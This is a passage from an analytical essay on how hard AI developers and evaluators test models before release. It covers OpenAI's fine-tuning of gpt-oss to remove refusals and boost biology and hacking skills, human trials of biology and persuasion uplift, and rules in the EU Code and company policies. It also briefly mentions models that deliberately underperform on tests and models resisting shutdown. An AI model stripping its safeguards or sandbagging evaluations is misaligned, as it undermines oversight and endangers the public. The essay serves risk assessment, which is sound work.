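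| Best of the three other open models | 74.6 | 76.8 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Human experts | 80 | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

Scores changed most on the questions that needed long answers, where the original model scored zero because it refused every question. It gained 71.5 points there, 62.5 of them from being made to comply. Adding the web browser raised the four scores by an average of 4.2 points, and the extra biology training added another 2.2. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the margins of error on some tests are several points wide.

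The fine-tuned model scored below o3 on all four tests. (According to the paper's text, it scored one point higher on practical knowledge, but the chart shows it 1.2 points lower.) The human figures are only a rough guide, because OpenAI calculated them differently from test to test. On ProtocolQA, for instance, the human figure of 54 percent is a high standard, since the median expert scored 42 percent.

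The biosecurity organisation SecureBio helped run four further tests, on which the extra biology training lowered the average score by about one point. The training had focused partly on finding errors in protocols, the model's weakest skill in early experiments, so the gains on OpenAI's own tests may not carry over to biology in general.

Wallace and colleagues also collected many independent answers from the model to each multiple-choice question and took the most common one, but scores did not improve. This fits AISI's finding that extra computation helps less when a model cannot check its own answers.

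### Almost no gain in hacking

The hacking version did slightly better than the original on professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, but the difference was within the margin of error. The hacking version scored 3 percentage points below o3. On OpenAI's cyber range, no model completed any of the five scenarios without hints. As with GPT-5, a score of zero doesn't show whether a model made partial progress.

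Wallace and colleagues give several reasons for the small gain. Removing refusals and adding web browsing had helped most in biology, but they did little here. The original model had never refused a hacking task in these tests, and the model did not try to browse in 74 percent of its attempts. Browsing turned up something useful in only 4 percent. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in the skills involved, so a little more training on hacking tasks did not fix these weaknesses.

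The team tried three other techniques, including one in which the model proposed several actions at each step and chose the best. None added more than four percentage points. It also estimated how far repeated attempts could take an attacker, using the formula

chance of success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the chance of success on one attempt and α allows for attempts that tend to fail for the same reason. When α is 1, the attempts are independent and the formula is the one used earlier for many attackers. When α is lower, each repeat adds less. If α were 0.5, for example, 367 attempts would be worth only about 19 independent ones.

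The team estimated from the model's results that it would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75 percent of the professional tasks. That may be affordable. Attempts at AISI's own hacking tasks cost $10 on average. At that price, 367 attempts would cost less than $4,000 per task, and a model as small as gpt-oss should be cheaper to run. Wallace and colleagues thought well-resourced attackers could make that many attempts on their own machines, for instance when searching open-source code for flaws. Attackers trying to stay hidden on someone else's live system probably could not make that many.

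### The decision to release the model

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews evidence about severe risks, concluded that even the fine-tuned versions had not reached High capability in either domain. OpenAI also judged that the release would not make the best open-weight models much more capable in biology, since another open model already scored about as well on most tests.

TroubleshootingBench was an exception. The fine-tuned model scored 7 points more than the best of the other open models, and even the original gpt-oss model led by almost 5. OpenAI had not fine-tuned the other models or given them a browser, so their best achievable scores were probably higher. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available. They also warned that a series of releases, each slightly better than the last, could eventually reach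 a dangerous level. Mowshowitz made the same objection. He also reported that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt saw about a 25 percent chance that people would later judge the model to have been High, but still thought the release made the world safer on balance.

The comparison with o3 was less reassuring than it may seem, because o3 was itself close to the limit. According to METR, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests OpenAI used at the time, all except ProtocolQA. Much of the case for releasing gpt-oss therefore depended on ProtocolQA, where the fine-tuned model scored 14 points below the median expert. The extra biology training had added less than 3 points on that test, so more of it would probably not have closed the gap, though a different approach might have.

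According to Infosecurity Magazine, Wallace said the aim was to estimate a rough "upper bound" on the possible harm. But in the model card, OpenAI repeats its usual warning that capture-the-flag scores are probably lower bounds, and that description fits the whole study better. One team's best result with the methods it tried is a better lower bound than a test of the unmodified model, but others might achieve more.

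### What the outside reviewers asked for

METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed an early draft and unpublished details of the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered urgent.

Some of the changes affected the results directly. OpenAI corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overstated how well models did, then retested all the models. It also trained the model more on the skill ProtocolQA measures, added TroubleshootingBench, and tried a stronger scaffold in the hacking tests. It reported refusals separately from real failures and stated more clearly what resources it assumed an attacker would have.

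OpenAI rejected a recommendation to use its stronger scaffolding method in every test because it expected little further gain. It also kept ProtocolQA in its risk assessment after a reviewer suggested dropping it as an imperfect measure of real laboratory problems. OpenAI thought removing the test would leave a major gap.

METR had made 17 of the recommendations, six of them urgent. It considered five of the urgent ones fully implemented. In the sixth, METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for rating a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not tell METR what they were or how it had chosen them. Without those thresholds, outsiders cannot calculate how large a safety margin OpenAI left.

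In the review, OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain, so a reviewer who thought a capability would take three months to draw out could not get that tested. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. METR did so and says it did not change its conclusions.

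### How much the separate effort added

OpenAI trained and tested gpt-oss separately for biology and hacking, much as separate single-goal attackers would. It did not do this for AI self-improvement, the third category it tracked. Wallace and colleagues thought the model was far from High capability in that category and that a little more training would not help much, since the original training had already covered many similar tasks. The biology category officially includes chemical weapons, but all its tests were about biology.

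The results give a rough estimate of what an evaluator with too many domains would have missed. An evaluator can remove refusals and add a browser once, then use both changes in every domain. Only the last step, the extra training in biology or hacking, requires separate work for each domain. An evaluator who skipped it would have recorded biology scores about 2 points lower on OpenAI's main tests and hacking scores that were hardly different. In the earlier model, this is the case where most of the useful work is shared, so an evaluator loses little by splitting effort across domains.

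That estimate applies only to the kind of separate effort OpenAI made, which had clear limits despite the company's staff and computing power. Wallace and colleagues say their specialised data was small and left out many skills. Their scaffolds were basic and had no coordinator like the one in XBOW's system, although earlier research had found that a coordinator helps. It might have stopped gpt-oss from abandoning promising approaches.

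OpenAI also used one team, which was working towards a release date. An attacker with less money but no deadline might eventually find something the team missed, and so might one of the many others who can now work on the model. Because the weights are open, an independent team could check this by spending a year on gpt-oss in one domain and comparing its scores with OpenAI's. The comparison couldn't separate the effects of focus, time and later methods, but the underlying model would be the same.

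### Open-weight models since gpt-oss

Whether fine-tuning can restore a dangerous capability may depend on what a model learned in its original training. OpenAI reduced the biology in gpt-oss's training data, roughly halving some datasets, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, for which OpenAI had not made the same cuts. More thorough filtering may work better. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* describes the Deep Ignorance project, in which researchers filtered out material related to biological risk before training much smaller models. Those models scored near chance on tests of such knowledge. An attacker would have to teach a model filtered this way the missing knowledge, which is harder than getting a model to use what it already knows.

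Newer open-weight models are much more capable. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported on the nonprofit SaferAI's tests of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, and it refused none of the tasks SaferAI gave it. An attacker would not need to remove refusals on such tasks, the step that had the largest effect on gpt-oss's scores.

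Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and did not answer questions from the news site TechCrunch. Z.ai may have tested fine-tuned versions privately, and other developers of leading open models may have done more. Mowshowitz wrote in 2025 that Meta and DeepSeek showed no sign of considering malicious fine-tuning before they released their models.

OpenAI has not always tested its closed models this way either. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, praised the gpt-oss study but said that the company had once promised equally rigorous testing for all its most capable models. He said it broke that promise and later quietly dropped it.

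A developer repeating the study today would also find it harder to reach the same conclusion. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives that closed 2026 model a score of 68 percent on a test of specialised biological knowledge. In 2025, o3 scored about 55 percent on SecureBio's test of the same name, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 48. An open model only a few months behind the best closed ones would probably outscore o3, so its developer could not use o3 to show that the model was below High.

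## Biology and persuasion tests that depend on human participants

The biology scores for gpt-oss came from written questions, which a developer can put to a new model within days. The scores don't show whether the model's answers would help someone do laboratory work. Testing that requires human participants and takes several weeks. Persuasion tests also need human participants, because they measure changes in people's opinions.

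### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. From June to August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone in a laboratory in Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. A randomly chosen half could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other half had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The participants attempted five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, without being told which methods or materials to use.

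The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without AI (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the trial could not show whether AI helped. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4 percent with AI and 18.8 percent without. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

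AI showed some signs of helping with parts of the work. In the cell culture task, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The researchers later added an analysis that pooled all the tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

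Specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had expected much more, forecasting that 27 percent would complete the central tasks with AI and 12 percent without. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

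### How well the novices used the models

The trial measured both the models' knowledge and how well participants elicited it, and their elicitation was modest. Participants had a four-hour course on using AI and could not study the tasks outside their sessions. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might help a model identify what went wrong in an experiment. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, while AISI's older limit allows 2.5 million for a single attempt at a hacking task.

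People who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so more use might not have helped. Models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials for the cloning task, and a novice may not be able to recognise such mistakes. The AI group asked for their first materials sooner than the other group but were right about equally often. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show hand movements that are hard to describe in text.

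Each participant had about 150 hours to focus on one series of tasks. Both groups had this time, so the trial can't measure how much focus helps. A single-goal team that included a biologist and spent months building tools around a model would be very different from these participants. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case. They also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so even the people who finished had not shown that they could do the whole job alone.

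### Written tests and the release window

AI helps novices much more on written and coding tests than in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices' accuracy across a range of these tests was about 5 percent without AI and over 17 percent with it. On a virology test, the average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277. The overall improvement is more than threefold, above the top of the plausible range for a typical laboratory task. The two studies used different people and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a written test can overstate what a novice could do with the same model in a laboratory.

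That conclusion should not be extended to specialists, who can tell good advice from bad and ask better follow-up questions. A written test might understate what they could achieve. Trials with expert teams would be harder to run, according to METR (2026), which had a researcher on the laboratory trial. Experts are harder to recruit than novices, and success is harder to define when the task is to invent something new.

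Even the novice trial could not have fitted into a release window. It lasted 39 working days, about twice the 20 that the European code of practice considers adequate for most evaluations. Preparing and running it took four people more than a year, and AI companies launched four new leading models while it was under way. Money was less of an obstacle, since the trial cost $1.9 million and METR puts the cost of two well-known biology benchmarks at about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. A developer can reuse a benchmark on its next model, but METR notes that models now outscore experts on most benchmarks within months, after which the tests can no longer rule much out.

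METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, alongside the quick tests that developers repeat for every model. The trials would show how far to trust the quick tests. Adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are there. This approach would work only for hosted models, because developers could still strengthen their safeguards if a trial turned out badly.

### Anthropic's statement on Claude Opus 4.6

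When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it concluded that the model could not substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. But it warned that clearly ruling out this level of capability "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime".

Anthropic's automated biology tests for this threshold were largely saturated, with the model scoring so close to the top that they no longer gave useful evidence of inability. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on expert judgement and on trials that compared people with and without the model. In one trial, on creative biology, participants with the model did about twice as well as those without it, but the experts broadly judged that no single plan was highly creative or likely to succeed. In another, on virology protocols, participants with the model made fewer critical errors but did not avoid them entirely,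 and their protocols would not have worked.

Because the human trials took longer, Anthropic ran them on an earlier, helpful-only snapshot of the model. It used the automated tests to check that the snapshot was about as capable as the released version. A saturated test can give two models similar scores even if one is better, which weakens this check.

More effort on the same tests would not have removed all the doubt. Anthropic also said it had a limited understanding of who might attempt such an attack and what they would need, partly because some of that information is restricted. An evaluator who worked only on biology would have the same difficulty, while the staff of a state programme would at least know their own plans and where they were stuck.

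In June 2026 Anthropic again concluded that a new model, Claude Mythos 5, fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of that decision, found that Anthropic had apparently introduced no new automated test for this threshold since May. MCNAIR urged Anthropic to develop new ones with third parties and to enlarge the tests with human participants.

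### Slow feedback for attackers and evaluators

An attacker working on hacking can run hundreds of attempts and see within minutes or hours which ones worked. Laboratory work is much slower. Participants in the 2025 trial could make as many attempts as they liked, but cells need days to grow, and even the service that checked their DNA samples took up to 24 hours to send results. Until a result arrives, neither an attacker nor an evaluator knows whether the model's advice was good. Having the model answer repeatedly in the meantime adds little, as the plateau on the medical test HealthBench suggests.

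Slow feedback therefore lowers both achievable and measured capability. If one round of an experiment takes a week, an evaluator with two weeks completes two rounds and an attacker with a year completes 52. If a round took a day, both would complete seven times as many, and the attacker's advantage in the logarithmic model would still be 1.4b.

This changes when one round takes longer than the release window. If an experiment takes three weeks, the evaluator finishes none and the attacker finishes 17, so the evaluator learns nothing from the experiment before the window closes. Dropping the other four risk domains would not help. With more staff and equipment, the evaluator could run many experiments side by side, but it could not use the result of one to improve the next in time.

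Evaluators also have to use safe substitutes for the real task, and they may not know how closely the substitutes match it. An attacker can work on the real task, but risks discovery and accidents that someone typing at a computer does not face.

Automation could speed up both attackers and evaluators. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes early cases in which AI directs the design of experiments and people do the physical work. If machines did that work too, models could learn from their own experimental data, and biology would become more like hacking. For now, an attacker's laboratory skill probably matters more than how many hours they spend prompting. OpenAI's extra biology training for gpt-oss could not supply that skill either.

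### What training a model to persuade adds

Persuasion research comes closest to directly measuring what tuning for one goal adds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 models. Each participant rated their agreement with statements of a political opinion on a 100-point scale, discussed the issue with a model instructed to change their mind, and rated the statements again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these participants' final opinions with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

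The researchers tried two kinds of persuasion training. In the first, they fine-tuned models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. In the second, they used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, which predicts how much a reply will change the participant's opinion. At each turn, the main model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. The table shows how much these and other changes increased the shift in opinion.

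| Change | Added shift in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Reward model, with open-weight models | 2.3 |
| Reward model, with commercial models | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, open-weight models | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Prompt to argue with facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.6 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

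The reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. An evaluator who tested only the ordinary version of Llama would have missed about a third of the tuned version's effect. Among the open-weight models, a tenfold increase in training compute added 1.8 points, so the reward model's 2.3 points matched the gain from roughly 19 times as much compute.

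Commercial models gained much less from the reward model. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which gives the reward model less variation to select from. The developers' general training mattered more. GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. As with gpt-oss and METR's scaffolds, one team's targeted work added little to models that a developer had already trained thoroughly. It might have added more if the team could have changed the commercial models' weights, or had used the reward model to choose between replies to different prompts.

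Changing the prompt gave a similar gain for less work. Asking for facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt, "Be as persuasive as you can". Anyone could write that instruction, but an evaluator would have had to test the team's eight prompts on people to learn that it worked best. Asking for appeals to the listener's moral values, which persuasion research had recommended, did worse than the basic prompt.

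The reward model took much more work to build. At nine minutes each, 56,283 conversations come to roughly 8,400 hours of participants' time, but the team only had to collect the data once and could then use it with several models. A group interested only in persuasion could have such a system ready before a new model appeared, much as XBOW did for hacking, and so could an evaluator. Several of the researchers, including Hackenburg, worked at the UK AI Security Institute, so a body that tests many kinds of risk has already done this specialist work once, though it took about five months and used models that were already available, rather than being done in a release window.

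Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the best model, prompt, training and personal information would produce a shift of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. The 6.5-point difference is probably larger than the capability gap a competent evaluator would leave, because the average includes weaker models and prompts that worked badly.

### Accuracy and the limits of a survey

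The more persuasive set-ups were also less accurate. In the most persuasive combinations, 29.7 percent of the models' factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0 percent on average. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 percent.

False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. In one test, a model told to make information up made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The successful set-ups had a high number of claims in common, with about 22 per conversation in the most persuasive combinations, compared with fewer than six on average. A company that wants a trustworthy product has a reason to avoid trading accuracy for persuasion, but someone running an influence campaign may not care. An evaluator who tests a model under the developer's usual standards of honesty could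 therefore miss some of its persuasive capability.

Opinion change in a survey is an imperfect measure of influence. The participants were paid and had to stay for at least two turns of conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would voluntarily hold long, fact-filled political discussions with an AI system. The opinions were also about policies on which the public had no overwhelming view, and a shift on a scale after a nine-minute conversation is not the same as a changed vote. About 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. An evaluator with only two weeks could measure the initial effect but not how much of it lasted that long.

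These limits affect the absolute size of the effect more than the comparison between set-ups, because all the participants were in the same artificial situation. The results are therefore better evidence of what tuning adds than of how many people a real campaign would persuade.

An attacker might also use human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. At least in written conversation, a well-funded group could not do better just by hiring talented people, so it has more reason to spend its effort on the model.

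### Domains that developers leave out

Developers disagree about whether to test persuasion before a release. Google added "harmful manipulation" to its safety framework in September 2025 and said that its new tests included human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Harmful manipulation was one of the four main domains in Google DeepMind's November 2025 risk report on Gemini 3 Pro, and it remains in version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*. The company still describes its threshold for dangerous manipulation as exploratory, and Google DeepMind (2026) explains how its studies with people inform the tests. Anthropic also tests persuasion, but its influence-campaign test for Mythos 5.1 used simulated targets.

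OpenAI tested its o1 models for persuasion in 2024, but in April 2025 it removed the category from its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its tests for severe risks. It said it would rely instead on rules for how its models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) quoted one critic who called the change a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming. Another safety researcher, who spoke anonymously, thought it reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release.

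OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* does list harmful manipulation as a severe risk. But OpenAI says it is still at an early stage in working out how to assess this risk, and that monitoring after release may often be better than testing before it. Monitoring has the advantage of detecting real campaigns instead of relying on paid volunteers' survey answers. However, it can't detect what people do with downloaded weights, and OpenAI published gpt-oss four months after dropping the category. The experiment with Llama 3.1 8B shows that a group with enough data can make even a small open-weight model considerably more persuasive.

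If nobody tests a domain, the model has no measured capability there, so the capability gap can't be calculated and the developer has no basis for an inability argument.

Chemistry is close to that position. In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic said that it ran no specific internal tests of chemical risk because it prioritized biology, though it did monitor for chemical misuse. By September 2026 it had conflicting ratings of Mythos 5.1 from chemists. OpenAI builds safeguards against both chemical and biological weapons, but it also prioritizes biological tests, and it ran no chemistry tests on the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

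Both companies give the greater potential harm from biological weapons as a reason, and the choice is defensible when staff are limited. But it leaves a weak point for an attacker who would use either kind of weapon. Governments and companies may have unpublished results that they have good reasons not to release in detail. There seems to be no public chemical equivalent of the laboratory trial, and no public experiment in which two teams put different amounts of effort into the same model on a chemical task. Without such an experiment, outsiders cannot estimate b for chemistry, even roughly.

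## Rules that ask evaluators to match an attacker's effort

Evaluators can keep the capability gap small by testing a model at least as hard as an attacker would. European rules and several companies' policies now include some version of this standard. To apply it, evaluators have to choose which attacker to match, work out what skills and resources that attacker could use, and decide which risk domains to prioritize if they can't match the attacker in all of them.

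### Comparing labour and skill

In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer describes this kind of testing as substituting a red team, meaning testers who play the attacker, for the people the developer worries about. If the red team is at least as capable as those people and still fails to get dangerous results, the people should fail too. While the model and its surroundings stay fixed, the developer only has to compare the two groups' labour and skill to judge whether the red team is good enough. In Clymer's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors would probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might misuse the model, and each contractor would probably be more skilled.

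Barnett and Thiergart argued that a failed test is good evidence if evaluators are reliably better at elicitation than attackers. Developers can use Clymer's comparison to check that condition, but headcount alone can be misleading. A hundred contractors working for two weeks put in 200 person-weeks, or 40 per domain if they split their time equally among five domains. One attacker working for six months puts in 26 person-weeks, which is still less than the red team spends on each domain. Ten attackers working for six months put in 260, or 6.5 times the red team's effort in any one domain. If all the contractors had worked on that domain, the ratio would be only 1.3.

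Clymer accepts that no red team can outdo the whole research community, which keeps publishing better scaffolds and fine-tuning methods. But the red team can read the same publications as a lone terrorist, so it can stay ahead by testing the model again as methods improve. As long as the model remains on the developer's servers, the developer can notice and respond to a dangerous improvement. If a developer re-tests every six months, though, and a better method could appear at any time, attackers would have it for three months on average before the next test.

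Re-testing is much less useful once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer can no longer withdraw the model or add safeguards. For the release to be safe, the red team would have had to match methods that nobody had invented yet. Clymer doubts that any red team could stand in for the entire machine-learning research community. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, for example, it could imitate only an attacker with the methods of 2025.

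### The European Union's standard

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have all published the weights of large models, are not on the Commission's list of signatories.

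In the chapter's third appendix, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, call for elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, such as fine-tuning the model, improving the prompts, and adjusting the computing, scaffold and tools. At a minimum, developers must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the harm. They must also match the scaffolds and tools that the model's ordinary users are likely to have.

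This wording leaves developers a good deal of choice. They have to match an attacker's capabilities, but they may need fewer hours if their staff are more skilled or better equipped. They also write the scenarios that determine which attackers are relevant. When it discusses protecting models from theft, the chapter describes one attacker in numbers. This is a group comparable to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals that spends several months and up to €1 million on one operation and already has major infrastructure for attacks. Developers don't have to use this group as their standard for elicitation, but it is a useful reference point.

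The requirements for staff and computing are less precise. Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. A suitable person might have a relevant PhD, have designed a widely used test, or have worked in the field for three years. The teams need enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. They should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Outside evaluators must get adequate resources too.

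Samwald and colleagues give at least 20 business days as an example of testing time, and consider this appropriate for most risks and test methods. Signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. At 20 days per risk, one team assessing them in turn would need 80 business days, or 16 weeks. If the team had only 20 days for all four, each would get five. Under logarithmic returns, this would lower each score by 0.60b, or 6 points if b is 10.

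Four teams working in parallel would avoid that loss but might still fall well short of the attacker. Suppose the ten professionals in the Code's description work for three months, or about 650 staff-days. If one team of five evaluators spends five days on each risk, each risk gets 25 staff-days. With b at 10 points, the attacker would score about 14 points higher. If each risk had its own team of five, it would get 100 staff-days, and the difference would fall to about 8 points. Specialisation therefore removes about 6 of the 14 points, and the rest comes from the attacker's larger team and longer schedule.

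Loss of control doesn't fit this comparison, because the danger comes from the model's own behaviour and there may be no human attacker to match. Evaluators still have to spend time on it and try to rule out that the model is deliberately underperforming.

The Code also lets a developer skip outside evaluation of a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Among other conditions, the new model must not score more than negligibly higher than the old one on any relevant lightweight benchmark. This comparison can mislead if there are too few benchmarks. GPT-5 did no better than o3 on OpenAI's own hacking tests but showed progress on Irregular's.

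### What companies promise

Most developers with a published safety policy say that they want to find a model's full capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists this intention among the features that such policies share. Fewer companies relate their elicitation to a particular attacker. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI scored the policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria. Four of these criteria bear directly on matching an attacker:

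| What the policy should cover | Highest scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Why the elicitation is thorough enough to match attackers | OpenAI 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75% | Five companies at 0% |
| How often the company repeats its tests | Anthropic 100%, Naver 90% | Seven at 10% or below |
| How later fine-tuning and scaffolds could improve the model | Anthropic and Microsoft 50% | Seven at 10% or below |
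| Changes outside the company, such as more capable attackers or cheaper elicitation | Google DeepMind 50%, Meta 25% | Ten at 10% or below |

SaferAI scored written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The last row is still a concern, because a company that doesn't track how attackers are changing will soon be unable to tell whether it is matching them.

Microsoft's promise is the most practical one for evaluators who cannot afford to match an attacker's full effort. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), "resources applied to elicitation should be extrapolated out to those available to actors" in the relevant threat models. Microsoft can therefore test with a smaller budget and estimate what a larger one would achieve. It first made this promise in February 2025 and retained it in the February 2026 version.

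OpenAI's policy aims for the high end of the elicitation it expects from attackers, given the access those attackers will have. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's staff propose an amount comparable to what a motivated attacker would do. They think doing more would probably be too conservative and a poor use of effort, but they leave open how much is right because someone can always find another way to improve a model's performance.

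That is a reasonable objection to hiring 100 contractors for every domain, but a much weaker one to raising the token budget, since AISI's long hacking runs cost about $10 each on average. Evaluators can afford to use more computing power than most attackers, even if they can't match the attackers' specialist staff.

### Extrapolation and safety margins

A worked example shows how Microsoft's approach could produce a safety margin. Suppose a model scores 28 percent on a hacking test after 5 staff-days of elicitation and 34 percent after 20. Four times the effort added 6 points, so b is 6/log₁₀(4), or about 10. If the attacker is the ten-person group with 650 staff-days, its estimated score is

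34 + 10 × log₁₀(650/20) ≈ 49 percent.

If the developer considers the model dangerous at 50 percent, the model narrowly passes. The safety margin is about 15 points, so the evaluators' own score has to stay below 35 percent.

This margin depends heavily on b. If b were 12, the attacker would reach 52 percent and the model would fail. On a 100-task test, that would require the model to solve only about one more task after the extra work. Evaluators therefore need many tasks and repeated runs to measure the slope, and should extrapolate from the high end of its plausible range.

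The slope also depends on the scaffold, as the CyberSecEval 2 results showed, so evaluators should measure it with the best scaffold they have. A formula also can't account for resources that evaluators lack entirely, such as a state's private data on vulnerabilities. Evaluators must use their judgement to decide how much margin to add for these. Samwald and colleagues likewise give no number when they call for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" in comparisons between models.

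Outsiders can check an estimate like this only if the developer records how it elicited the model. Goemans and colleagues recommend an independent review of that record, including transcripts of individual runs. A reviewer could then tell whether the model failed because it lacked the skill or because the tester set something up badly.

### Which attacker to match

Companies mostly agree that the first attacker to consider in biology is a non-expert. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, reports that developers of advanced AI have converged on a threshold for help to such people. A model crosses it by substantially reducing the skill, resources or time that a low-skilled person would need to create a biological threat. Companies can also plan for stronger attackers, and the scenarios in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* include both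 state and non-state groups.

But an evaluator can't tell from labels such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" how much effort to match. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Zhang found that 4 of 12 company policies described no attacker for either cyber or weapons of mass destruction. Magic, which develops coding models, gave one of the most specific descriptions, of an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing.

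Zhang proposes that evaluators describe an attacker by six attributes, each divided into four or five levels:

| Attribute | Lowest level | Highest level | What evaluators could adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Writes prompts in existing products | Goes beyond known AI methods | Prompting alone, or also scaffolds and fine-tuning |
| Prior domain knowledge | None | Mastery of the field | Hints on steps the attacker could do without AI |
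| Organisational capacity | One person or a very small group | An institution of 100 or more people | Number of sessions and division of roles |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large permanent facilities | Software and equipment |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Test budget |
| Time horizon | Under a day | Over six months | Length of the test, including time to learn the environment |

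Two attackers who seem "moderately capable" can require quite different tests. One of Zhang's examples is a graduate researcher with several months, access to a university laboratory and less than $1,000. Another is a criminal group of five with up to $1 million, some skill with AI and only a few days. An evaluator could imitate the researcher by recruiting people with expertise and testing whether the model helps them plan. The group is more likely to need help learning about its target, and it could pay for many more attempts.

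Zhang argues that tests run on very small budgets may systematically underestimate what moderately or well-funded attackers could do. AISI's results with larger token budgets support this for hacking, but the point is weaker for biology and medicine.

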